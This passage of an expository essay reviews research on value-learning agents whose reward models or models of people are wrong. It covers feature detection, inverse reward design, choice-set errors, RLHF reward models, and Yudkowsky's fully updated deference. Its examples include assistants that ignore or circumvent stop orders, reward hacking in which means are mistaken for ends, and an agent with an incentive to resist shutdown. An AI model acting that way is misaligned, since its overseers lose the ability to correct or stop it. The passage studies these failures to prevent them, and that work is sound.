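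The standard learning rule produces this mistake automatically:

new weights = old weights − α · (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The minus sign is there because the arm minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and α sets how fast it learns. Any push that changes a known feature changes that feature's weight, whatever the push was for.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy relies on the assumption that people don't waste effort. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The arm therefore compares her push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and computes

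β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints. This β runs in the opposite direction from Milli's. A high value means that she chose an efficient push for some goal the arm knows about, and a low value means that her push looks almost random.

Suppose her push has a squared effort of 10. If the gentlest push with the same effect has a squared effort of 9, then β̂ = 7/2 = 3.5, and she probably meant to lower the cup. If a squared effort of 1 would have been enough, β̂ is 7/18, or about 0.39, and she was probably trying to do something else. The arm turns β̂ into a probability that her push concerned a feature it knows. The lower that probability, the less the arm updates, and at zero it learns nothing from the push.

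To calibrate this, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once as it carried a cup, to change its height above the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then computed β̂ as if the arm's model had included different subsets of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so an arm that learned from every push would have learned a lot that was wrong.

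Another 12 people then corrected an arm that was learning as they did so. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the arm lacked the feature that the person was asked to correct. Everyone tried both the standard rule and the cautious one, without knowing how either worked. The arm's path was significantly closer to the desired one under the cautious rule when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two rules did equally well when the arm had the feature (p = 0.9991).

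Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious arm (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. One would expect this, because the cautious arm avoids learning something false about the table but still has no way to represent what the person wants.

### When detection fails

In their longer 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The arm's hypotheses used three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The arm kept a joint probability distribution over 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. If β was low for every combination of weights, the arm could conclude that none of its hypotheses explained the demonstration.

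Twelve people showed a robot arm how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, and ten of the demonstrations led the arm to assign high confidence to the correct weights. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which involved a feature missing from the arm's model, it assigned low confidence to every hypothesis, as intended.

The researchers then changed the starting position, so that some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The arm inferred with high confidence from such a demonstration that she cared about the laptop. Other people took paths that ignored the laptop, and the arm's confidence fell again when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations. A wrong explanation fits better the more closely a known feature tracks the missing one, as with floor space and keepsakes.

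The agent can also infer that a variable is missing when none is. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The arm scored a path by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the ideal demonstration would have lowered the cup to just above the table immediately. A single human demonstration therefore looked poor even though the arm had the right feature, and the arm needed all 12 demonstrations to identify that feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

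They describe another limit as fundamental. The more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them will explain any single input, even a mistaken one, so the robot needs many varied inputs to find out that no hypothesis explains them all. But a shutdown command may be the only input of its kind that an agent ever receives.

### A hypothesis for "none of these"

Designers can build this kind of doubt into ordinary Bayesian updating by adding a hypothesis that the person wants something outside the formula. Take the office robot whose prior covers only θ from 0.5 to 1, and whose owner's θ is 0.1. Suppose the designers give "none of these" a prior probability of 1%, and under this hypothesis the owner is equally likely to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The probability of two staples is then 1/3 under "none of these" and 0.003 under every other hypothesis, so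 each pair of staples multiplies the odds of "none of these" by 111. Its probability rises to about 53% after the first pair and 99.2% after the second.

Adding a "none of these" hypothesis would also alert Carey's faulty attic assistant. If the assistant also gave this hypothesis a starting probability of 1%, and expected every available order to be equally likely under it, an order to sweep the yard followed by an order to shut down would raise that probability to about 99%.

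But "none of these" contains no reward function, so the robot can't use it to choose an action. If the designers make all actions equally valuable under this hypothesis, it adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect the robot's choice. The office robot would then be 99.2% sure that it had misunderstood its owner and would still go on making ninety paperclips.

The designers therefore have to choose how the agent responds, and the papers on detection recommend different responses. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should stop and ask for clarification, but that a robot assisting someone close by may appropriately dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. Dismissing the correction is sensible for a robot arm that would otherwise learn something false about the table, but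 it would be the worst possible response from an attic assistant whose owner has just told it to stop.

Whether to learn from an input and whether to act on it are separate decisions. The cautious arm could stop moving without changing its weights, but its method of estimating β̂ doesn't make it stop, so a designer would have to add that rule by hand.

A "none of these" hypothesis requires less advance knowledge than any other remedy here, because nobody has to name the missing feature. But it works only if the robot can tell the relevant orders apart, as Carey's merged actions show, and if its other hypotheses explain her behaviour badly.

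### Adding features in advance

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This works if the extra features happen to include what the person cares about. An attic assistant with 500 features for dust, weight, colour and resale value still has no feature for keepsakes, and with so many features it can fit a wrong explanation to almost anything the person does.

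Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, in an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. For example, it infers from the player's actions what a roof should look like and completes it. It outperformed imitation learning and model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't plan ahead with a model of the game.

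That number shows how many goals an assistant can handle, but little about which goals they are. The goals differ in what the player wants built. If a player enjoyed building and wanted to put up the last wall herself, a longer list of houses wouldn't include that wish.

### Learning a feature from a person

Designers can let the robot ask people what they care about, rather than guess beforehand. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) builds on the detection method described above. If a push gives a β̂ below a threshold, the robot stops updating its weights and asks the person to teach it a feature.

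She does this with "feature traces". To teach the arm about distance from a laptop, she places its hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The feature's value should start near 1 on each trace and fall steadily to near 0, so the earlier of any two points on a trace should score higher. A trace with 21 points gives the robot 210 such comparisons. Ten traces give it 2,100, plus 90 that match their starting points with one another and their end points with one another.

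A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to its formula with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push and updates the weight. Returning to the push matters for correction in general because it lets the robot reconsider an instruction that made no sense to it when it was given.

In tests with a real robot arm and a simulated user study, the method needed less human input than learning from complete demonstrations and learned rewards that generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended it so that people could teach features one at a time before teaching the robot how to combine them. Participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive.

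The network can build a feature only from what the robot senses. In the 2020 paper, the inputs were 27 coordinates for the arm's joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of the robot's hand. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations between them, so they report results for features trained on one or the other. Somebody therefore had to know which kind of measurement the missing feature needed. With these inputs, an attic assistant could learn to keep away from a particular shelf but not to spare letters, since coordinates don't distinguish letters from old newspapers.

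The person also has to know which variable is missing and be able to demonstrate gradual changes in it. That is reasonable to expect when the variable is distance from a laptop, but harder when it is the sentimental value of a box.

### Treating the designer's formula as evidence

The remedies so far need a person to object. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward formula as possibly wrong before anyone objects. In its example, a designer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt instead of grass. She tests it on maps with only these kinds of terrain. Her formula doesn't mention lava because she never thought of it, so the robot may drive straight through any lava it meets after she deploys it.

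Under inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the maps she wrote it for. If w* is her true set of weights and w̃ the set she wrote down, the robot assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward from following w̃ on the test maps)

where "true reward" means reward under w*, and β is now higher for a more competent designer. None of Alice's maps contained lava, so every possible weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour. Her formula therefore carries no information about lava, and the robot's posterior for that weight is the same as its prior.

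Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. These average 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights from its posterior and judge each step of a route by the sampled weight that makes that step look worst. For lava, that weight is −10, so the robot goes around.

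Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because shifting a feature's zero point can change which option has the better worst case. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results when the robot compared each route with its average behaviour on Alice's maps. This makes it fall back on the kind of route she had in mind.

The method was tested on grid maps that were 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot had a lava feature whose weight Alice had not considered. In the harder version, it had no such feature, only 50 measurements for each square, which followed a different pattern for lava than for other terrain. In both versions, the robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the formula literally.

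The method worked less well when Alice first trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, and based her formula on the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labeled lava as a target. As with Carey's merged actions, the robot lost the distinction between lava and the other squares before it began to reason about reward.

Inverse reward design thus needs measurements in which the unforeseen thing looks unfamiliar, and a prior that includes at least a rough approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees only the red, green and blue values of each square. A little arithmetic shows how badly this could go. If targets are pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red, then a target has the red value of lava and the green value of grass. Any linear reward without a constant term must therefore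 satisfy

reward(target) = reward(lava) + reward(grass)

If a target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Every reward function that fits Alice's formula on known terrain then assigns lava a higher reward than the target, so worst-case planning can't help.

If the attic assistant can tell handwriting from print, and its designers tested it only on newspapers, inverse reward design would make it hesitate over the box of letters. It would also give the assistant a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the assistant would think throwing out the box might be harmful. But if its sensors register handwriting and print alike as "paper", the box looks familiar and the assistant throws it out.

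Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything new will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that the robot will eventually have to ask its designer about what it doesn't recognise.

### Recent work on asking

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study what such a robot should ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on holding the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. Either she doesn't care about the laptop or she couldn't attend to everything at once.

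Her demonstrations can't show whether she doesn't care about the feature or doesn't attend to it. In the model, the probability of a demonstration depends on each feature's weight, θᵢ, multiplied by the attention she paid to that feature, βᵢ. The product is zero in either case, so her behaviour is the same. A standard method would take the varying distances as evidence of a low weight.

The robot instead looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It first simulates many robots, some with rewards that depend on the feature and some without, to estimate how much variation to expect. A language model helps judge which features a person is likely to care about. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance from the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations and in a user study with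 a real arm, the robot learned the person's reward significantly better by asking these targeted questions than by asking random ones or continuing to observe passively.

This solves a related problem, in which the feature was already in the robot's list and only the evidence about it was missing. Merker and colleagues assume such a list, and it has to be short because the robot compares every subset of it. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on the same kind of detection, but has the robot ask people which of two behaviours they prefer. It also assumes a list of candidate features.

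*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a human-written reward function and repeatedly corrects it using preferences between behaviours. This should need less data than learning a reward from scratch. But the person can reveal a missing term only if the behaviours she compares differ in it. If neither behaviour touches the letters, her preference gives no evidence about how much they matter to her.

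A more radical change is to let the hypothesis space grow. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) introduces GOOD, an agent for assistance games without a fixed list of goals. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals or refines old ones, and the agent removes those that no longer seem relevant. It ranks the rest by estimating how often each set would win a comparison with others.

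If the attic's owner says that the box holds her mother's letters, an agent of this kind can add "keep family letters" to its goals, although no designer thought of it. Removing a goal is also less final than giving it a prior of zero, since the language model can propose it again later. The agent is now limited to goals that the language model can put into words and that the conversation prompts it to propose. If the owner only says "stop", the language model has little information from which to propose a missing goal.

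People's actions can reveal some of what they leave unsaid. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents BALI, a method that uses a person's actions to work out what she meant by her words. With open-ended goals, it performed significantly better than GOOD and than methods that used only words or only actions. An owner who says "stop" and puts her hand on the box tells such a robot much more than one who says it from another room. To learn from the gesture, the robot still has to assume something about how people's words and actions relate to what they want.

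## A wrong model of how people choose

Every update uses P(a | θ), which comes from the model of the human, so an error in that model affects every update. Even if the formula can express the true reward and the prior favours it, the agent can end up assigning more probability to a wrong one.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), Freedman, Shah and Dragan think that models of people will probably always be a little wrong, and cite a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. Designers therefore need to know which errors do harm.

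### Options the person did not have

Freedman and colleagues describe a robot that watches a woman buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy one and buys it. The robot assumes that she saw both, so it concludes that she likes flashy packaging and would rather pay more for fewer peanuts.

The robot is wrong about her choice set, meaning everything she could have chosen. If C is the choice set, the robot assumes that she picks option c with probability

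P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r is her reward under θ and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A higher β means a more rational person here, the reverse of Milli and colleagues' convention.

Suppose the robot considers two kinds of shopper equally likely. A thrifty shopper values the cheap pack 2 more than the flashy one, and a showy shopper values the flashy pack 2 more than the cheap one. With β = 1 and both packs in C, a showy shopper buys the flashy pack 88% of the time and a thrifty one 12% of the time, so each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the odds in favour of "showy" by about 7.4. After three such purchases, the odds are about 400 to 1. But if C contains only the pack she saw, both kinds of shopper are certain to buy it, so the robot would learn nothing about which kind she is, even from a hundred trips.

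If a person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list of her options, the robot can easily tell that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe default. They studied the errors that this check can't detect. Their simulated robots watched a person cross four grid maps containing lava, and inferred how much she minded lava and long routes. The table gives the average regret, which is the reward a robot lost compared with one that knew her real options.

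| Was the best option open to her? | The robot's list of her options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot thinks so | Too long | 0.23 |
| No, but the robot thinks so | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. Negative regret means the wrong list helped by making the robot surer of the truth than the evidence warranted.

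Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. Suppose she would make the same choice from list X as from list Y. A robot that assumes Y when she is choosing from X loses some amount, and a robot that assumes X when she is choosing from Y gains the same amount. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. The theorem doesn't show that either mistake is harmless on its own, and it doesn't hold if the robot's extra options include one that she would have preferred.

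The last row contains the severe failures, with regret of up to 24.7. In one example, she could show the robot only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included that route and several shorter, cleaner ones, but not the even worse route she had rejected. Her choice was therefore the worst on its list. The robot applied Bayesian updating correctly and concluded that she wanted as much lava and as long a walk as possible, which is the opposite of the truth.

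Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that people might really have. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". On that map, the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected this route, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

### Assuming too much or too little of people

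A person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee may be unable to keep the cup level. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine a user whose best effort spills three-quarters of the coffee. IRL usually compares her demonstration with every movement the arm can make, and most of those spill less.

Suppose the arm starts out treating two rewards as equally likely, one for keeping coffee in the cup and one for spilling it, each running from 0 to 1, with β = 5. She then spills 75% of the coffee. If the arm models her options as spilling 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, it infers odds of about 12 to 1 that she wanted to spill. If it correctly models her as able to spill only 75% or 100%, it infers odds of about 3.5 to 1 that she wanted to keep the coffee in the cup. If it models 75% as her only option, the odds stay even.

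Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern holds in general for a person who always picks her best available option. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates her abilities becomes certain of the wrong reward, and one that underestimates them learns nothing. They recommend underestimating her abilities. Their method compares her demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions of the same path. In simulations and a user study, it inferred what people wanted more accurately than the existing methods they compared it with.

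Waiting for her to reveal her limits would take too long, because she is trying to show the robot what she wants, not what she can do. Even if she can make only two kinds of movement, tilting the cup and turning it over, the chance that she demonstrates the worse one in 50 attempts is at most 29% at β = 5.

Freedman and colleagues give the opposite advice, that designers should err towards a long list of options. The two papers cover different cases. In the grid maps, a long list did no harm on average when the best option was one the person could have chosen, but the joystick user can't keep the cup level. In Freedman and colleagues' worst case, the long list would have helped mainly by including the bad route that the person rejected. Jonnavittula and Losey's method also adds such clumsier alternatives, but not feats that the joystick user can't perform.

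The results on confidence also conflict. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a long list of options makes a robot overconfident, but in the grid maps it tended to make robots underconfident. This is probably because their proof assumes the person never errs, so each added option can only rule rewards out. If the robot expects errors, an added option that the leading hypothesis rates above the person's actual choice counts against that hypothesis, and may leave the robot less sure.

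Neither direction of error is safe when the order is to stop. Suppose an attic assistant accepts three orders, "carry on", "stop" and "spare the letters", but its owner doesn't know about the third. The assistant starts with equal probabilities for two explanations. If she treasures the letters, the orders are worth −20, 0 and 8 to her. If she only wants some quiet, they are worth −2, 0 and −2. She says "stop". With β = 1, the assistant calculates that someone who treasured the letters would almost certainly have asked it to spare them, so the odds become about 2,300 to 1 that she wants quiet. It stops, then finishes the job when she goes out. If it had modelled her as choosing between only the two orders she knew about, it would have put the chance that she treasures the letters at 53%.

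If the assistant had instead believed that "stop" was the only thing she could say, it would have learned nothing from the order. That is a good outcome for a robot arm learning about coffee, but an assistant already inclined to carry on would have continued despite the order.

### A wrong noise level

The model may be right about her options but wrong about how often she errs. Milli and colleagues proved that the effect of this mistake depends on how the robot estimates θ. Actions in their repeated game have no long-term consequences, so Q in their rule for orders, exp(Q/β), is θ multiplied by the features of the ordered action. The orders therefore depend on θ and β only through θ/β, where β is again higher for a more erratic person.

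A robot that uses maximum likelihood finds the θ/β that best explains the orders. If it assumes a β four times as large as the true one, its estimate of θ is four times what it would be with the right β. Every action's estimated reward grows by the same factor, so the robot still chooses the same action.

The Bayes-optimal robot also has a prior over θ, which doesn't depend on β. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that clearing the attic is worth 2 more to its owner than stopping, and a 10% chance that it is worth 2 less. An order to stop multiplies the odds that stopping is better by exp(2/β). If the assistant correctly believes that her β is 0.5, the factor is about 55, the probability that stopping is better rises to 86%, and it stops. If it wrongly believes that her β is 2, the factor is only 2.7 and the probability rises to 23%, so she would have to give the order three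 times before it stopped.

The maximum-likelihood robot has no prior, so it stops after one order under either value of β. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer it, although the Bayesian robot does better when the model is right. The maximum-likelihood robot also acts just as quickly on an order given by mistake.

This protection covers only an error in a single number that applies to all her choices. If she is careful about floor space but careless about keepsakes, multiplying the whole estimate by one number won't correct it.

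### Behaviour that fits opposite rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine both how she chooses and what she wants. A designer therefore can't count on avoiding these errors by having the agent learn both. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. The agent sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

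Any reward function fits any behaviour if the agent may choose the planner freely. Three pairs always fit perfectly:

- Nothing is worth anything to her, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- Whatever she does is worth 1 and everything else 0, and she always takes the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever she does is worth −1 and everything else 0, and she always takes the *lowest* immediate reward.

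The third pair treats the attic's owner as fully anti-rational, and the same reversal can be applied to a sensible account of her. Suppose she treasures her mother's letters and usually acts accordingly, with some ordinary human biases. If we reverse the sign of her reward function and have the planner reverse it again before acting, we get an account in which she hates the letters but acts against her own preferences, and so keeps them. Both accounts predict the same actions in every situation, so no further observation of her behavior can separate them. An agent that initially gave the two accounts equal probability would still do so after any number of orders to stop.

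The usual way to break this kind of tie is Occam's razor, a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The reversed account is only about two minus signs longer than the sensible one, so the prior hardly distinguishes them.

No explanation of her behaviour can be much simpler than the three perfect fits. Given any planner and reward that together explain her behaviour, a program can compute that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn the result into one of the three. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is probably much more complicated, because it has to state how strong each of her biases is. One well-known experiment found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods,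 and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would also have to describe that difference correctly.

That last step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, but the reversed account doesn't depend on it. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible pair could be the shortest program.

In practice, no designer gives an agent every conceivable planner. The agents in this field assume that people are roughly rational, which excludes the anti-rational owner from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no observation of people could justify this assumption. They call such assumptions normative, and think that people rely on shared ones whenever they judge each other's motives. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough and that data can supply the rest.

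### How large an error inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Some error in the model may be inevitable, and even a small one can lead the agent to infer a θ far from the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose behaviour in every situation is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The squared error in the θ inferred for this person is more than half the largest possible in the hypothesis space.

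The construction is adversarial. The person differs from the model only in being unusually fond of precisely the actions that appear in the data, and not of actions almost identical to them. Hong and colleagues doubt that real people are like this. Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in θ, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. In that case

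expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between person and model

so halving the model's error halves the bound. The assumption roughly means that making an option more rewarding never turns her away from it. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate won't make her switch. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

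The bound can be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted person, they bound the divergence by

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where γ and γ′ are the factors by which the model and the person discount each further step into the future. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a model that assumes 0.99 and a person who uses 0.9, this comes to 900 nats. In the example of the person who picks A or B, a difference of 0.2 nats per choice was enough for the agent to settle on a false hypothesis.

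Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted or were still learning the task, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the agent's model of them. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The agent's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way they really played.

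This test was fairly easy, because the agent had to learn only one number and each better model mixed perfect play with a copy of the players' own behaviour. A designer without that copy may improve the model in one respect and make it worse in another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how the theorems measure error. Multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far in squared distance but doesn't change which behaviour is best. Multiplying the same function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two reward functions that are close in squared distance but rank every pair of behaviours in opposite order. So a small squared error doesn't guarantee that the agent will do roughly the right thing. They also object that the theorems assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack.

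They use a distance between 0 and 1 instead, which is 0 only if two reward functions rank all possible behaviours identically. A model of the human, f, is then ε-robust to the way she really behaves, g, if four conditions hold:

1. Any reward that f infers from behaviour produced by g lies within ε of the true one.
2. The same is true of behaviour produced by f itself.
3. She never does anything that f considers impossible.
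4. f and g really do differ.

Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives a way to find out which errors a model tolerates. It counts two reward functions as close enough if they are equivalent in some chosen sense, such as ranking all behaviours alike. If a model yields a close enough reward function when it is correct, it still does so for a person it describes wrongly only if she always behaves as it predicts for some reward function equivalent to her own.

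A wrong noise level passes this test, because a person who is more erratic than the model assumes behaves exactly like a modelled person with the same reward scaled down, and scaling doesn't change the ranking. The peanut shopper example fails it, because a thrifty woman who can't see the cheap pack behaves as the model predicts for someone who likes to pay more.

Human errors in choosing are rarely as simple as a change of scale. Skalse and Abate later analysed the standard models, including optimal and noisily rational behaviour, and found that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification. Very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, though Hong and colleagues' experiments show that it doesn't always do so. But a designer who wants a guarantee has to know that people's errors in choosing are of the harmless kind, and to know that she needs the accurate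 model of people that she lacks.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often rely on the same kind of inference. Raters see two answers and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe the common rule, which goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. For single answers it amounts to

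P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the peanut shopper's formula with two options and β = 1. It assumes that all raters share one reward function r and that all comparisons have the same level of noise. The following examples show what a model fitted with this formula learns from plenty of data when either assumption is false.

Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B to 70% of raters and 6 less to the other 30%. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 51% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A 0.05 higher than B. But averaged over the raters, A is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.1 relative to B. The minority's strong preference has little effect on the score because raters can do no more than pick B every time, however much they dislike A.

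The formula doesn't settle whether raters' rewards should be averaged in this way, because it assumes that all raters want the same thing. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Uneven noise in raters' choices distorts the reward model's scores. Suppose that correctness and politeness are each worth 2, but correctness is harder to judge, so raters are four times as erratic about it. Between two equally polite answers they pick the correct one 62% of the time, and between two equally correct answers they pick the polite one 88% of the time. The reward model learns a weight of 0.5 for correctness and 2 for politeness. It therefore scores a polite wrong answer 1.5 higher than a blunt correct one, although the raters value the two equally. Milli and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this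 error because the noise differs between comparisons.

Raters may also lack information. Suppose a correct answer is worth 3 more to them than a wrong one, but 90% of them mistake the wrong answer for the correct one. They pick the wrong answer 86% of the time, so the reward model scores it 1.8 higher than the correct one. The raters chose well given what they believed, like the shopper who never saw the cheap peanuts.

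A better estimate of what the raters want doesn't always solve this. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state but is wrong about which of two switches leads there. Any reward function she would accept as correct sends the robot to the unsafe state. They prove that in such cases no single reward function is right under both her model of the task and the robot's. They suggest that the robot should instead infer the outcome she expects and aim for that.

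### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund and colleagues examine a mistake that remains even if all raters agree and are well informed. For example, Alice might choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she is eating them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The comparison rule doesn't distinguish between these cases because it assumes that people judge only immediate outcomes, when they also judge what those outcomes will lead to.

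Their main example has three states, which we can picture as resting, digging and harvesting a garden bed. Resting is worth 0 a day, and each day there is a 1 in 15 chance that the soil is ready to dig. A day's digging is worth −1. The gardener can then keep digging or harvest, which is worth 20, but after a harvest the bed has to rest again. A full cycle takes 17 days on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 a day. The worst policy is to dig forever, at −1 a day.

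Suppose raters compare two short clips that start from the same resting bed. In one, the gardener starts to dig, and in the other, nothing happens. The raters prefer the digging because a harvest will follow. The reward model has no term for what follows, so it assigns the reward to the digging itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough single-step comparisons like this one, the learned reward equals the value of each state up to a constant, where "value" includes all the reward people expect later.

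In the garden, digging scores 16.8 higher than resting by this measure, and harvesting scores 18.9 higher than resting. An agent that digs every day collects 16.8 a day, but one that runs the full cycle collects only 2.1. The agent therefore digs forever, even though neither the raters nor the optimiser made a mistake.

Longer clips show more of the actual reward, so the reward model learns a mixture of reward and value. Even a small share of value can keep the agent from harvesting. If the learned reward is 13% value and 87% true reward, digging scores about 1.31 a day and the full cycle 1.24, so the agent still never harvests. If the harvest is worth 1,000 and the bed rests for 100 days on average, the agent stops harvesting once value makes up a little over 1% of the mixture.

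The garden is so sensitive because the agent can't return very often to the thing people want, but can return as often as it likes to a step on the way there, even though that step is worth less than the average day. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this example, and they expect real reward models to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. They cite a real case from a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

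They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose reward model is learned from choices between transcripts of real therapy. Good therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then build up to longer periods. The reward model may assign reward to the short exercise itself. Since a cured patient stops coming, the AI would get more reward by repeating the exercise and never moving on. The company could correct this once it noticed, but the AI might then settle on some other step towards a cure.

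A shutdown can go wrong in the same way. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent whose operators want it to shut down, and whose reward model has learned to reward each step towards shutting down. The agent may have an incentive to stay on, because it can keep collecting reward for those steps only while it is running.

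## What happens to deference once learning is finished

A value-learning agent defers to a person because she knows something about the reward that it doesn't. Once the agent has learned what she knows, it no longer has that reason to defer. An agent is fully updated when it has learned everything about the reward that it believes it can learn, and from then on it expects to learn nothing new from her orders.

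Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, turned this into an objection to the whole approach in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* (about 2017). He argues that an agent that can foresee the end of its learning may refuse a shutdown at the beginning so that it can learn.

### The sixth option

Yudkowsky describes an agent that assigns a probability of one third to each of three candidate utility functions. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The agent believes that humans know which candidate is right and would achieve a fairly good outcome by that measure if left to themselves. It starts to act on the first candidate, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first candidate is wrong. It can then keep acting on the first candidate, switch to the second, switch to the third, aim for the best average of the second and third, or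 shut down and leave matters to the humans.

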